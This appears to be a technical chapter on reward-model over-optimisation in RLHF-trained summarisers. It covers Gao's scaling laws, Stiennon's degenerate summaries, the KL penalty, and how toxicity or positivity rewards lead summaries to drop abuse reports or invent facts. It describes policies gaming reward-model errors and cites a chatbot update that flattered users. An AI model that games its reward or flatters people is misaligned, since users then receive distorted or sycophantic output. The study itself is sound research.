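Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* gives an idea of what a larger test can detect. It uses the same classifier and the same "nothate" output, which made training converge more smoothly than the alternatives the team tried, but its models continue texts instead of summarising them. The team trained only on prompts with a toxicity above 0.3 and tested each model on 400 toxic prompts from another dataset. Mean toxicity fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, a drop of about five standard errors. For a model with 6 billion parameters, it fell from 0.170 to 0.151, a drop of less than one standard error, so even 400 outputs per model can leave a small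 improvement in doubt.

The developer would get a more precise answer by sampling several summaries of each dialogue from both models. For each dialogue, they would average each model's scores and subtract one average from the other, so that differences between dialogues cancel out.

Before the long runs, the developer should confirm that the first KL reading is close to 0. The control runs should use the same code and dialogues but shuffle the rewards within each batch, so that a summary's reward no longer depends on its wording. If toxicity falls as much in those runs as in the real ones, the classifier's scores didn't cause the fall.

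The people who check accuracy should mark every statement that the dialogue doesn't support. They should also mark any missing events, using a list drawn up before training of what each summary must mention, such as a threat, a refused refund or a burglary. Training would count as a success if the summaries became less abusive by both measures of toxicity, with no more unsupported statements or missing events than the starting model's summaries. If the threats disappeared along with the abuse, the summariser would have learned to leave out part of what happened.

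## When the score rises and the summaries get worse

The detoxification exercise trained its summariser so briefly that the classifier's score barely moved. Longer training can raise almost any reward model's score, but beyond some point the summaries get worse while the score keeps rising. This is called *over-optimisation*, and it can ruin a summariser even if the reward model passed its tests.

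### Why very high scores are suspect

A reward model's score equals a summary's true quality plus an error. The error is mostly small for summaries like those the reward model was trained on. But a summary can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As the summariser is trained to score higher, overrated summaries tend to make up more of its output.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, a summary that scores c points above average has an expected quality above average of

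c × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

When quality and noise have equal variances, a summary that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain why summaries get worse.

For summaries to get worse while the score rises, the reward model's errors have to grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which will keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. A tone classifier could fail in the same way. One "wonderful" in a hotel review is good evidence of a happy guest. The classifier has probably seen few texts with six of them, and it may well score those even higher. Gao and colleagues call this *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that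 a measure stops being good once people make it a target. They think it caused most of the decline in their own experiments.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a policy does well on its training sources and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy gets high rewards on new sources too because, as Lambert explains, it has become better at what the reward model measures. Scoring summaries of held-out sources with the same reward model will therefore reveal overfitting but not over-optimisation.

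A second reward model can reveal when the score is rising but the summaries are getting worse. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of preference comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer carried over to the other's. This method only catches errors that the two models don't share. Two tone classifiers trained on halves of the same review collection would probably both overrate the summary with six "wonderful"s.

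### Stiennon's over-optimised summaries

The best evidence about summaries comes from Stiennon and colleagues. They trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the weight of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The labellers' preference for the policy's summaries rose with light optimisation, but with more it fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, higher reward model scores went with summaries that the labellers liked less.

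Stiennon's paper includes samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. The summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so the divergence was more than 5 nats per token. On average, each token was at least 180 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. For comparison, Ziegler's team aimed for 6 to 10 nats over a whole story continuation.

One human-written summary is by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to learn gymnastics. The policy's version starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a plea to change "this dumbass shitty ass policy". The other samples follow much the same template, whether the post is about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent or old scars. Somebody stubbornly does or puts off something despite a reasonable compromise, and three question marks follow. The writer then says the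 problem is "negatively effecting" two areas of life "thoght wise" and begs for help.

Stiennon and colleagues point out that the samples still convey the rough gist of each post, though it is sometimes very rough. For one post, the human-written summary describes a girlfriend who is secretive about her own use of social networks, while in the policy's version she snoops through someone's personal things.

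Parts of the template match biases the team found in its later reward models, which overrated long summaries and, in the smaller version, summaries that ended by asking for advice. The misspellings are harder to trace to the training data. Labellers can't have compared many summaries containing "thoght wise", so the reward model had to extrapolate a score for it, and training favours text whose extrapolated score is high. The swearing is a warning for anyone who wants non-toxic summaries, because it came from training on a reward for quality.

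The team's main runs, with the final reward model, stayed much closer to the supervised summariser. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers less often on the trained policy's summaries (62%) than on the supervised model's (70%). The labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to 60% (with a standard error of 6 points on the lower figure), probably because the trained policy's summaries were closer to each other in quality and so harder to rank. The reward model still agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with each other, so its lower agreement is not clear evidence that over-optimisation had begun.

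ROUGE did worse. Its agreement with labellers fell from 57% on the supervised model's summaries to 50%, which is no better than chance. The team also optimised ROUGE directly with *best-of-N* sampling, which generates N summaries of a source and keeps the one with the highest score, using values of N up to 2,048. Summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models, then fell faster. ROUGE is a fixed formula with no training data, so over-optimisation can affect any measure that tracks quality imperfectly, not just neural networks.

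### The policy that wrote about weddings

In a second-hand account from OpenAI, researchers accidentally over-trained a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and it collapsed in a similar way. Whatever text they gave it, the continuation ended up at a wedding party. The story usually got there by a plausible route, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Because the account describes an accident with free text, it illustrates the failure but doesn't measure it.

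The online discussion of this story attributes the weddings to a reward that depended only on the sentiment of the continuation. The sentiment model was weak and probably gave weddings much higher scores than other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation of every opening. If the model had been rewarded for answering a user's request, the best answer would have been different for each request. The reward model also scored each text separately, so it did not penalise repeating the same idea in every story.

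A tone classifier that reads only the summary would likewise give its highest score to the same text, whether the source is the bakery fire, the job cuts or the hotel review. The KL penalty counteracts this, but may be too weak to prevent it. Suppose the accurate summary of the job cuts is ten trillion times as likely under the reference model as a summary about a wedding, and the wedding summary scores 5 points higher. The natural log of ten trillion is about 30, so the ideal policy would still give the wedding summary a higher probability if the penalty weight were below 5/30, or about 0.17.

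### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring the whole curve would have taken too many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

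One of the instructions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With the second-smallest proxy discussed in detail, a 12-million-parameter model, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score and a lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, which the gold model also wrongly scored above the sponge, at 0.55 against 0.48. The gold model stands in for human judgement but makes errors of its own, and the experiment can't measure the harm those errors would do. Results for single questions are also noisy, and the pattern is clear only in averages over many questions.

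The team plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the start.

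For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone. Let u be the share of the starting model's output that scores lower than a given summary. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N × u^(N−1), so the log-ratio between the two distributions is log N + (N − 1) log u. The average of log u over best-of-N samples is −1/N, which gives

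KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

if no two summaries tie. Doubling a large N adds only about 0.7 nats.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mislabels this distance as the maximum score.) With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and the gain there is 1.

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
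|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

In this example, choosing from 16 summaries gets 79% of the greatest possible gain. Whatever the curve's constants, a quarter of the peak's KL divergence gives three quarters of the maximum gain, so stopping well short of the peak loses little. At four times the peak's KL divergence, the whole gain is gone.

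The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more slowly afterwards. The gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. In practice, however, reinforcement learning can reach a much higher KL than best-of-N. Best-of-N would need about 200 billion samples per source to reach 25 nats, while Stiennon's policy reached 250 nats through training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxies had smaller β for both methods, so the gold score began to fall only after more optimisation. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL.

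KL is a poor way to compare different methods. PPO had a much higher KL than best-of-N for the same gain, because best-of-N only selects from what the starting model already writes, while training can also change the text in ways that don't affect the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, at equal average reward, labellers judged PPO and best-of-N summaries similar in quality, although the PPO policy was further from the supervised model.

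### What a KL penalty can't prevent

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not produce better text at a given distance from the reference model, although developers use it partly for that purpose. When they ran PPO with various penalty weights and plotted the gold score against KL, all the runs followed the same curve. A heavier penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve, much like stopping training early. At the same KL, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no measurable gain in gold score, so the extra reward came entirely from the proxy's error.

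This fits the formula for the ideal policy, which has no term for true quality. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend heavily on the training settings. Lambert's textbook says the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, but doesn't cite an experiment for it. Either way, the penalty is useful for limiting how far a run goes, provided that somebody has found out where the limit should be.

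*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under some conditions, no KL penalty weight is safe when reward errors are *heavy-tailed*. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For example, if errors above x occur with probability 1/x³, the reference model writes a summary overrated by more than 1,000 points once in a billion attempts. A policy that writes such a summary once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise writes like the reference model, gains at least 1 point of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats.

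If the errors are more extreme, the policy can gain the same average reward with even less KL divergence. Writing a summary overrated by a million points once in a million attempts takes only about 0.00003 nats. The same method works for a gain of 10 or 100 points, so the reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero and the true quality of the summaries stays about the same. This would also be hard to spot by reading samples, because if one summary in a thousand is bad, a reader who checks 100 has less than a 10% chance of seeing one.

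This doesn't work when errors follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is 1, errors above 10 are so rare that using them to raise the average reward by 1 point would take about 5 nats of KL divergence, while shifting the whole distribution up by 1 point takes only half a nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty improves true quality without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound.

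They then checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, although the result for the larger model on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one they found was very improbable under the reference model. A policy using it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from that model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse ones.

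If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't be why Gao's gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors depend on quality, and one of their examples shows how this could work. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but for middling ones, within one standard deviation of the average, it adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Outputs that score above 1 then have an average quality of 0.74. Those that score above 3 have an average of only 0.34, because few outputs are truly that good and many middling ones are overrated by that much. Raising the bar makes the selection worse, with no heavy tails anywhere. (Kwa and colleagues put the average at 0 for extremely high thresholds. It actually creeps back up toward 1, which is still far from the unlimited improvement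 that independent errors allow.)

For an attribute reward, errors that depend on summary quality are a more realistic worry than heavy-tailed errors. A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed. But when the source is sad, a positivity classifier's errors clearly depend on quality, because a false summary can be more cheerful than any true one.

### Evidence from newer models

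Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods still degrade in a similar way as the policy moves further from the reference model.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger policies over-optimise less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods like DPO. It also cites Gao's result that policy size made little difference, and a finding that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards.

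*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write out their verdicts. It reports that several evaluations from 2024 and 2025 distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set from the performance of a policy trained with it.

Lambert's recent example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot that made it extremely flattering. When a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour by weighting supportive answers too heavily relative to accurate ones. The case resembles a positivity reward taken too far, but the labels could equally have rewarded flattery from the start, in which case the reward model worked as trained.

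In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran an experiment like Gao's with newer models to find out how much additional comparison data helps. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to chat prompts, and the team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score.

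The height of that peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow. If the height is proportional to √(log M), doubling Stiennon's 64,832 comparisons would raise the peak by about 3%.

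The theory behind the formula treats optimisation as choosing the best from a set of answers whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Comparisons provide information only about the answers they include, and M comparisons include at most 2M answers. The best of n such answers is about σ√(2 log n) better than average. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain can't exceed

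σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimisation brings no further gain, so they recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). If every answer were relevant to every prompt, 64,832 comparisons would put that at about 11 nats, and the true figure should be lower.

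In this theory, an ideal reward model treats any answer outside its data as average, so too much optimisation is wasted but does no harm. A real reward model extrapolates beyond its data, as Stiennon's must have done with "thoght wise", so too much optimisation can lower quality.

Reward models also need a minimum amount of data. In Gao's experiments, those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A developer with a few hundred judgements of tone may therefore have too little data to train a reward model worth optimising. The threshold could be lower for a judgement as simple as cheerfulness, for which Ziegler's team needed only 5,000 comparisons to get strong results.

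Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy. PPO needs a larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a developer can't use the 11 nats as a limit for a PPO run on summaries. The developer has to find the limit by having people compare summaries from several stages of training, as Stiennon's labellers did.

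## How steering damages what a summary says

Stiennon's over-optimised summaries were so strange that any reader would have noticed the problem. A steered summary can also be fluent, pleasant and wrong, like the one in the detoxification exercise that had burglars borrowing a television. Most examples in this section use one invented letter from a tenant to a council's housing office:

"The new windows are lovely and the hall is bright again. The lift has been broken for six weeks. On Monday the landlord's son shoved my neighbour Yusuf on the stairs and told him Muslims weren't welcome here."

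### Six kinds of damage

| Damage | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The lift has been broken for six weeks." | "The lift is working again after six weeks." |
| Omission | "The tenant likes the new windows but has had no lift for six weeks." | "The tenant likes the new windows." |
| Euphemism | "The landlord's son shoved Yusuf on the stairs." | "The landlord's son and Yusuf had a disagreement on the stairs." |
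| Loss of who did what | "The landlord's son shoved Yusuf on the stairs." | "Yusuf got shoved on the stairs." |
| Copying | "The tenant is happy with the windows and the hall." | "The new windows are lovely and the hall is bright again." |
| Change of length | "The windows are lovely, but the lift is broken." | "The windows are lovely, but the lift is broken. The hall is bright too. What a lovely place to live!" |

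The invented repair is a faithfulness error, and the omission is a coverage error. The euphemism and the missing culprit are harder to catch. "Yusuf got shoved on the stairs" is true but leaves out who did it, and a lenient checker might also accept the euphemism "had a disagreement". But a housing officer who read only those summaries would have no reason to contact the landlord about his son.

Copying and changes of length affect which errors are likely, though they aren't errors in themselves. For example, a copied sentence is usually accurate, but a summary made of the two or three happiest sentences in a letter still misleads.

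### Why the reward permits the first four

An attribute reward computed from the summary alone carries no information about whether the summary fits its source. Suppose a summariser writes one summary for each of 500 letters, and someone shuffles the summaries so that each is paired with the wrong letter. Nearly all the summaries are now wrong about their letters, but the average reward stays the same because each summary keeps its score.

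The KL penalty offers some protection against gross mismatches. The reference model would almost never write about a stranger's boiler when summarising Yusuf's case, so a policy that regularly did so would incur a large penalty. The penalty may be much smaller for "The lift is working again", which differs from a likely summary by only a few words.

An invented fact can get the same reward as a true one. If the classifier scores "The lift is working again" above "The lift is still broken", training makes the first sentence more probable in the summary of every letter about a lift.

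Leaving out negative details raises the score because the classifier scores only the text in the summary. For example, it might give the sentence about the windows a logit of 3 and the sentence about the lift a logit of −2. If the summary's score is roughly the average of the two, the complete summary scores about 0.5, and deleting the sentence about the lift raises that to 3.

A euphemism is sometimes the right word. "Disagreement" would be a fair summary of an argument between neighbours about bicycles in the hall. The classifier can't detect which kind of event the letter describes, so it rewards the mild word in both cases. The KL penalty may also be small, because ordinary summarisers already use euphemisms. In the job-cuts example, the reference model wrote "streamlining its workforce" 9% of the time.

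An attribute reward can't correct a summariser that already mixes up who did what, because the classifier scores both versions about equally. In the 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged several sentences into a false one. Those models had learned from human-written summaries, some with a quality reward added, so steering didn't cause these errors. An attribute reward can also favour leaving the culprit out, if naming him makes a sentence sound more like an accusation.

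### How reports of abuse disappear

A toxicity reward is often most likely to damage the sentences that somebody most needs to read. The table gives four possible summaries of the tenant's letter, with invented probabilities and scores. The reward is a classifier's probability that the text is non-toxic. The last column applies the earlier formula for the ideal policy, with β = 0.1.

| Summary | Share under the reference model | Reward | Share after training |
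|---|---|---|---|
| "The landlord's son shoved Yusuf and told him Muslims weren't welcome." | 80% | 0.55 | 13% |
| "The landlord's son shoved a neighbour." | 15% | 0.80 | 30% |
| "The landlord's son had a disagreement with a neighbour." | 4% | 0.97 | 43% |
| "The tenant likes the new windows." | 1% | 0.999 | 14% |

The religious motive, which may turn an assault into a hate crime, drops out of 87% of the summaries, and more than half no longer mention an assault. None of the four summaries is itself abusive, so the training has removed nothing that would count as toxic under a sensible definition. Three of the four are also entirely true, so checking only for false statements would miss much of the damage.

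A stronger penalty would preserve more of the report. At β = 1, the first summary would keep a 75% share. But it would also preserve most of any real abuse the supervised summariser repeats, because the classifier may give a reported insult and an expressed one similar scores.

The loss would probably affect some groups more than others. The earlier tests found that toxicity classifiers overreact to words such as "Muslim" and "gay". If the landlord's son had told Yusuf that tenants in arrears weren't welcome, the full report would probably have scored higher, and training would have discouraged it less. A council that used such summaries to count cases of religious harassment could see the number fall while the harassment continued.

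### Copying and length

The best-known case of copying arose from a quality reward. Ziegler's "smart copiers" started from a language model without supervised training on summaries. After training on 60,000 comparisons, they copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Policies that started from a supervised summariser did so only 6% and 30% of the time. The experiments are old and the models were small, but they show how much the starting point can matter.

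On news, 78% of the summaries began by copying the article's first three words, but only 1.4% did when the article opened with a label such as "Fully charged:". The researchers couldn't attribute this selectivity to the reward model, because the untrained language model also skipped such openings.

There are two proposed explanations for the copying. First, the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. Second, the untrained model was accurate in only 6 of 30 summaries on each dataset, but it sometimes copied, and the copies were accurate. Labellers would have preferred those, so training would have made copying more common.

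That can't be the whole explanation, because labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news. Ziegler and colleagues therefore suspect that many labellers just checked for copied text. Labels arrived continuously during training, so by the time the team identified a careless labeller, some of that person's choices had already been used. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46%.

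An attribute reward could make the policy copy more or less of the source. A positivity reward may encourage copying when the source has cheerful sentences, as the tenant's letter does. A non-toxicity reward discourages copying the account of the assault, so the policy has to paraphrase it or leave it out. Paraphrasing is risky because Ziegler's paraphrasing models were much less accurate than the ones that copied, and getting names wrong is a serious error in an account of abuse.

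Length can change for similar reasons. A policy rewarded for positivity can add cheerful sentences. One rewarded for non-toxicity can write less, because a shorter summary has fewer words that the classifier might flag. Rewards for accuracy can also shorten summaries. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), one version of training with an entailment reward made news summaries 18% shorter on average and raised their overlap with the source's wording from 69% to 75%.

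### Drift toward neutral wording

A summariser's tone can also change when nobody rewards tone. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news, using human preferences about quality. In their example, a supervised summary calls a situation "deeply concerning", while the version after reinforcement learning might just state the facts.

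The study compared PPO with DPO, which learns directly from preference comparisons. In both methods, a higher β should hold the policy closer to the supervised model. The study's main measure, *sentiment variance*, is the variance of a sentiment classifier's scores across the summaries. It is low if most summaries have a similar tone.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from supervised | ROUGE-L |
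|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 0.210 | – | 35.8 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% | 36.2 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% | 36.8 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% | 37.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% | 36.4 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% | 36.7 |

Every trained model had a lower variance than the supervised one. Krasitskii and colleagues report a 30–40% reduction for PPO, but their printed values work out to 12%, 42% and 65%. Three annotators also rated 50 pairs of summaries, and the average rating for emotional expression fell from 3.4 for the supervised model to 2.1 after reinforcement learning. The test was small, but it supports the claim that the summaries became more neutral.

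Sentiment variance alone would be weaker evidence. If a positivity reward made every summary equally gushing, the variance would fall to zero even though none of the summaries would be neutral. The variance could also stay the same if a summariser made every happy source sound sad and every sad one happy. The team also compared the distribution of sentiment in the sources with that in the summaries. This would reveal the first problem but could miss the second, because it doesn't match each summary with its own source.

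When a source is sad, drift toward a more neutral summary raises the positivity score. A developer who adds a positivity reward to a quality reward could therefore easily credit the positivity reward with drift that the quality reward would have caused anyway. A control run with only the quality reward would separate the two effects.

### The multilingual results

In their multilingual paper from two months earlier, Krasitskii and colleagues compared summaries in eight languages with their sources. Sentiment variance fell by 25% in English (from 0.72 to 0.54), by 37.5% in Hungarian (from 0.64 to 0.40), and by more than 30% in Arabic and Finnish. The researchers suggest that languages with many word forms lose more because their emotional words take more varied and rarer forms.

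This comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because it doesn't include results for the supervised model. Shortening a text may itself change the tone. The researchers also kept only texts that a classifier had given a clear sentiment. Some of those texts will have had extreme scores by chance, and their summaries would tend to score closer to neutral even if the tone hadn't changed. The researchers used machine translation to produce the versions in other languages, and they acknowledge that it may have weakened some of the emotional wording.

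The later paper's results don't support the pattern across languages. After training, English has the lowest variance of the eight languages, at 0.121, compared with 0.175 for Hungarian and 0.187 for Arabic. By the paper's interpretation of variance, this would make the English summaries the most neutral. Krasitskii and colleagues still describe Finnish and Hungarian as the most affected, but they don't report each language's variance before training, so readers can't work out how much variance any language lost.

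The two papers also define the measure differently, the earlier one as the spread of sentiment within a text and the later one as the spread across the dataset. For the same models, datasets and values of β, the earlier paper gives variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44, and the later one gives 0.184, 0.121 and 0.073. A change of scale can't explain the difference, because the earlier paper's values fall by 24% from first to last and the later paper's by 60%.

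### Does the KL penalty cause the drift?

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty, arguing that it suppresses emotional words because they are rare or unpredictable. But the penalty depends on how far a word's probability has moved from the reference model's, not on how rare the word is. Suppose the reference model gives "terrifying" a probability of 2% in some context. The penalty pulls that probability back toward 2% whether training has raised it to 3% or lowered it to 1%, so it has no tendency to push it below 2%.

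A stronger penalty should therefore eventually bring the policy back to the supervised model, whose variance is 0.210. But in the table, the variance moves further from 0.210 at each higher β, and ROUGE-L also moves away from the supervised model's 35.8. The same happens with DPO, so an oddity specific to the PPO runs can't explain it.

Other research finds that the KL penalty, as expected, keeps a model closer to its starting point and helps preserve variety. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) tested KL coefficients of 0, 5, 50 and 500 (large because of the scale of its reward) on a different task, and found that higher ones kept the model closer to its starting point. In *SuperHF* (2023), a model trained without the penalty collapsed into writing very similar answers, while one trained with a coefficient of 0.35 stayed almost as varied as the original. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement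 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a stronger KL setting improved variety more than sampling at a higher temperature did. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves that, for planning tasks, the penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity. Variety isn't the same as emotional range, but it would be surprising if a penalty that preserves variety destroyed emotional range.

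The main evidence for blaming the KL penalty is that 82% of its estimated influence on the emotional words was negative, compared with 75% for clipping and 58% for the reward model. The researchers used a method called integrated gradients to estimate how each part of the training objective affected these words, then split each part's influence into positive and negative.

The 82% is therefore the fraction of the KL penalty's own influence that is negative, not the fraction of all suppression that comes from the KL penalty. If the reward model's total influence were 100 units and the other two had 10 each, the negative amounts would be 58 for the reward model, 8.2 for the KL penalty and 7.5 for the third. The KL penalty would then account for 11% of the suppression. The paper doesn't report the totals, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

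The multilingual paper attributes 62% of the total suppression to the KL penalty, 28% to the reward and 10% to clipping. Even if these figures are right, they don't show that the penalty made the summaries neutral. If the reward raised the probability of emotional words and the penalty only pulled it back to its original level, the penalty would also have a large negative influence on those words, but the summaries would end up about as emotional as the supervised model's.

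### What else could explain the table

The reward may favour neutral wording at first and something else when optimisation goes further. In the job-cuts example, the euphemism's share rose from 9% to 18% as β fell to 1, then dropped almost to nothing at lower values as the false summary replaced it. Neutral wording could follow the same course. The variance would then fall as β came down from a very high value, reach its minimum around 0.2, and rise again at 0.1 and 0.05. ROUGE-L could also improve and then decline, as quality often does with more optimisation. On this account, the reward causes the drift, and the three values of β are past the point where variance is lowest.

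Alternatively, the code may not have applied the penalty as intended. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that the penalty's effect depends on where it enters the calculation. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives the right correction on average, but adding it to the loss and letting the software differentiate it gives a correction that averages zero.

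A policy with only two possible summaries shows why. Let the first have probability p and the second 1 − p. If p increases by a tiny amount d, log p increases by d/p and log(1 − p) decreases by d/(1 − p). The policy writes the first summary with frequency p and the second with frequency 1 − p, so the average change is

p × d/p − (1 − p) × d/(1 − p) = d − d = 0

The reference model's probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the derivative, and a penalty of this form can't pull the policy toward the reference model, whatever β is. In theory it should have no effect, but in practice it adds noise. In Shah's experiments on mathematics, it made training unstable at two of the four values of β for Qwen2.5-7B and at three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

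Krasitskii and colleagues deduct the penalty from the reward in their main objective, as is usual for PPO, but treat the log-ratio as a separate loss in their attribution analysis. The separate loss may be only a way of describing the analysis. If the training code used it too, β didn't control the distance from the supervised model. That would remove the contradiction for PPO but leave the steady trend unexplained, and it wouldn't apply to DPO.

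A simpler explanation would be a mix-up over what β multiplies. If the order of the β values were reversed within each method, all the results would be as expected, and the variance and ROUGE-L would both approach the supervised model's as the penalty grew. Neither paper shows that this happened, and both report the trend in the same direction.

### The sentiment-aware penalty

Krasitskii and colleagues weaken the KL penalty on emotional words to reduce the drift. They multiply a word's penalty by 1 − γ if a lexicon or a confident classifier marks it as emotional, and leave it unchanged otherwise. With β at 0.10 and γ at 0.5, the penalty weight is 0.05 for emotional words and 0.10 for all others.

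Sentiment variance rose from 0.121 with the ordinary penalty to 0.158 at γ = 0.3 and 0.167 at γ = 0.5. The annotators' average rating for emotional expression rose from 2.1 to 2.9, still below the supervised model's 3.4. ROUGE-L fell slightly, from 36.8 to 36.5 at γ = 0.3 and 36.3 at γ = 0.5.

The paper describes this as reducing drift by 18.2% and 21.7% but doesn't give a formula. The natural calculation, dividing the variance recovered by the variance lost, gives much larger numbers. Variance was 0.089 lower under ordinary PPO than in the supervised model, and the new penalty recovered 0.037 or 0.046 of that, which is 42% or 52%. Dividing the recovered variance by the supervised model's total variance gives 17.6% and 21.9%, close to the published figures but not equal to them.

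Whichever formula is right, the method may be unnecessary. In the same paper, ordinary PPO with β at 0.05 had a variance of 0.184 and a ROUGE-L of 36.2. Halving the penalty on every word therefore restored more variance than halving it on emotional words, with almost the same ROUGE-L.

Combining this penalty with a positivity reward would be risky, because the penalty is weaker on the words the reward acts on. The three job-cuts summaries differ at "cutting", "streamlining" and "growing". If the classifier marks all three as emotional, setting γ to 0.5 has the same effect as lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25, and the false summary's share rises from 72% to 99.6%.

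### What would settle the question

Each run's measured KL divergence from the supervised model is the most useful missing number. If the divergence falls as β rises, the penalty is working, and the reward is the more likely cause of the drift. If it rises or shows no pattern, the code or the labels need checking before anyone interprets the sentiment scores.

Two further runs would take little compute. The first gives every summary the same reward, so nothing in the reward pushes the policy away from the supervised model, and its sentiment variance should stay near 0.210. If the summaries become neutral anyway, something other than the reward is responsible. The second uses a much higher β, such as 5, which should also bring the variance back to about 0.210.

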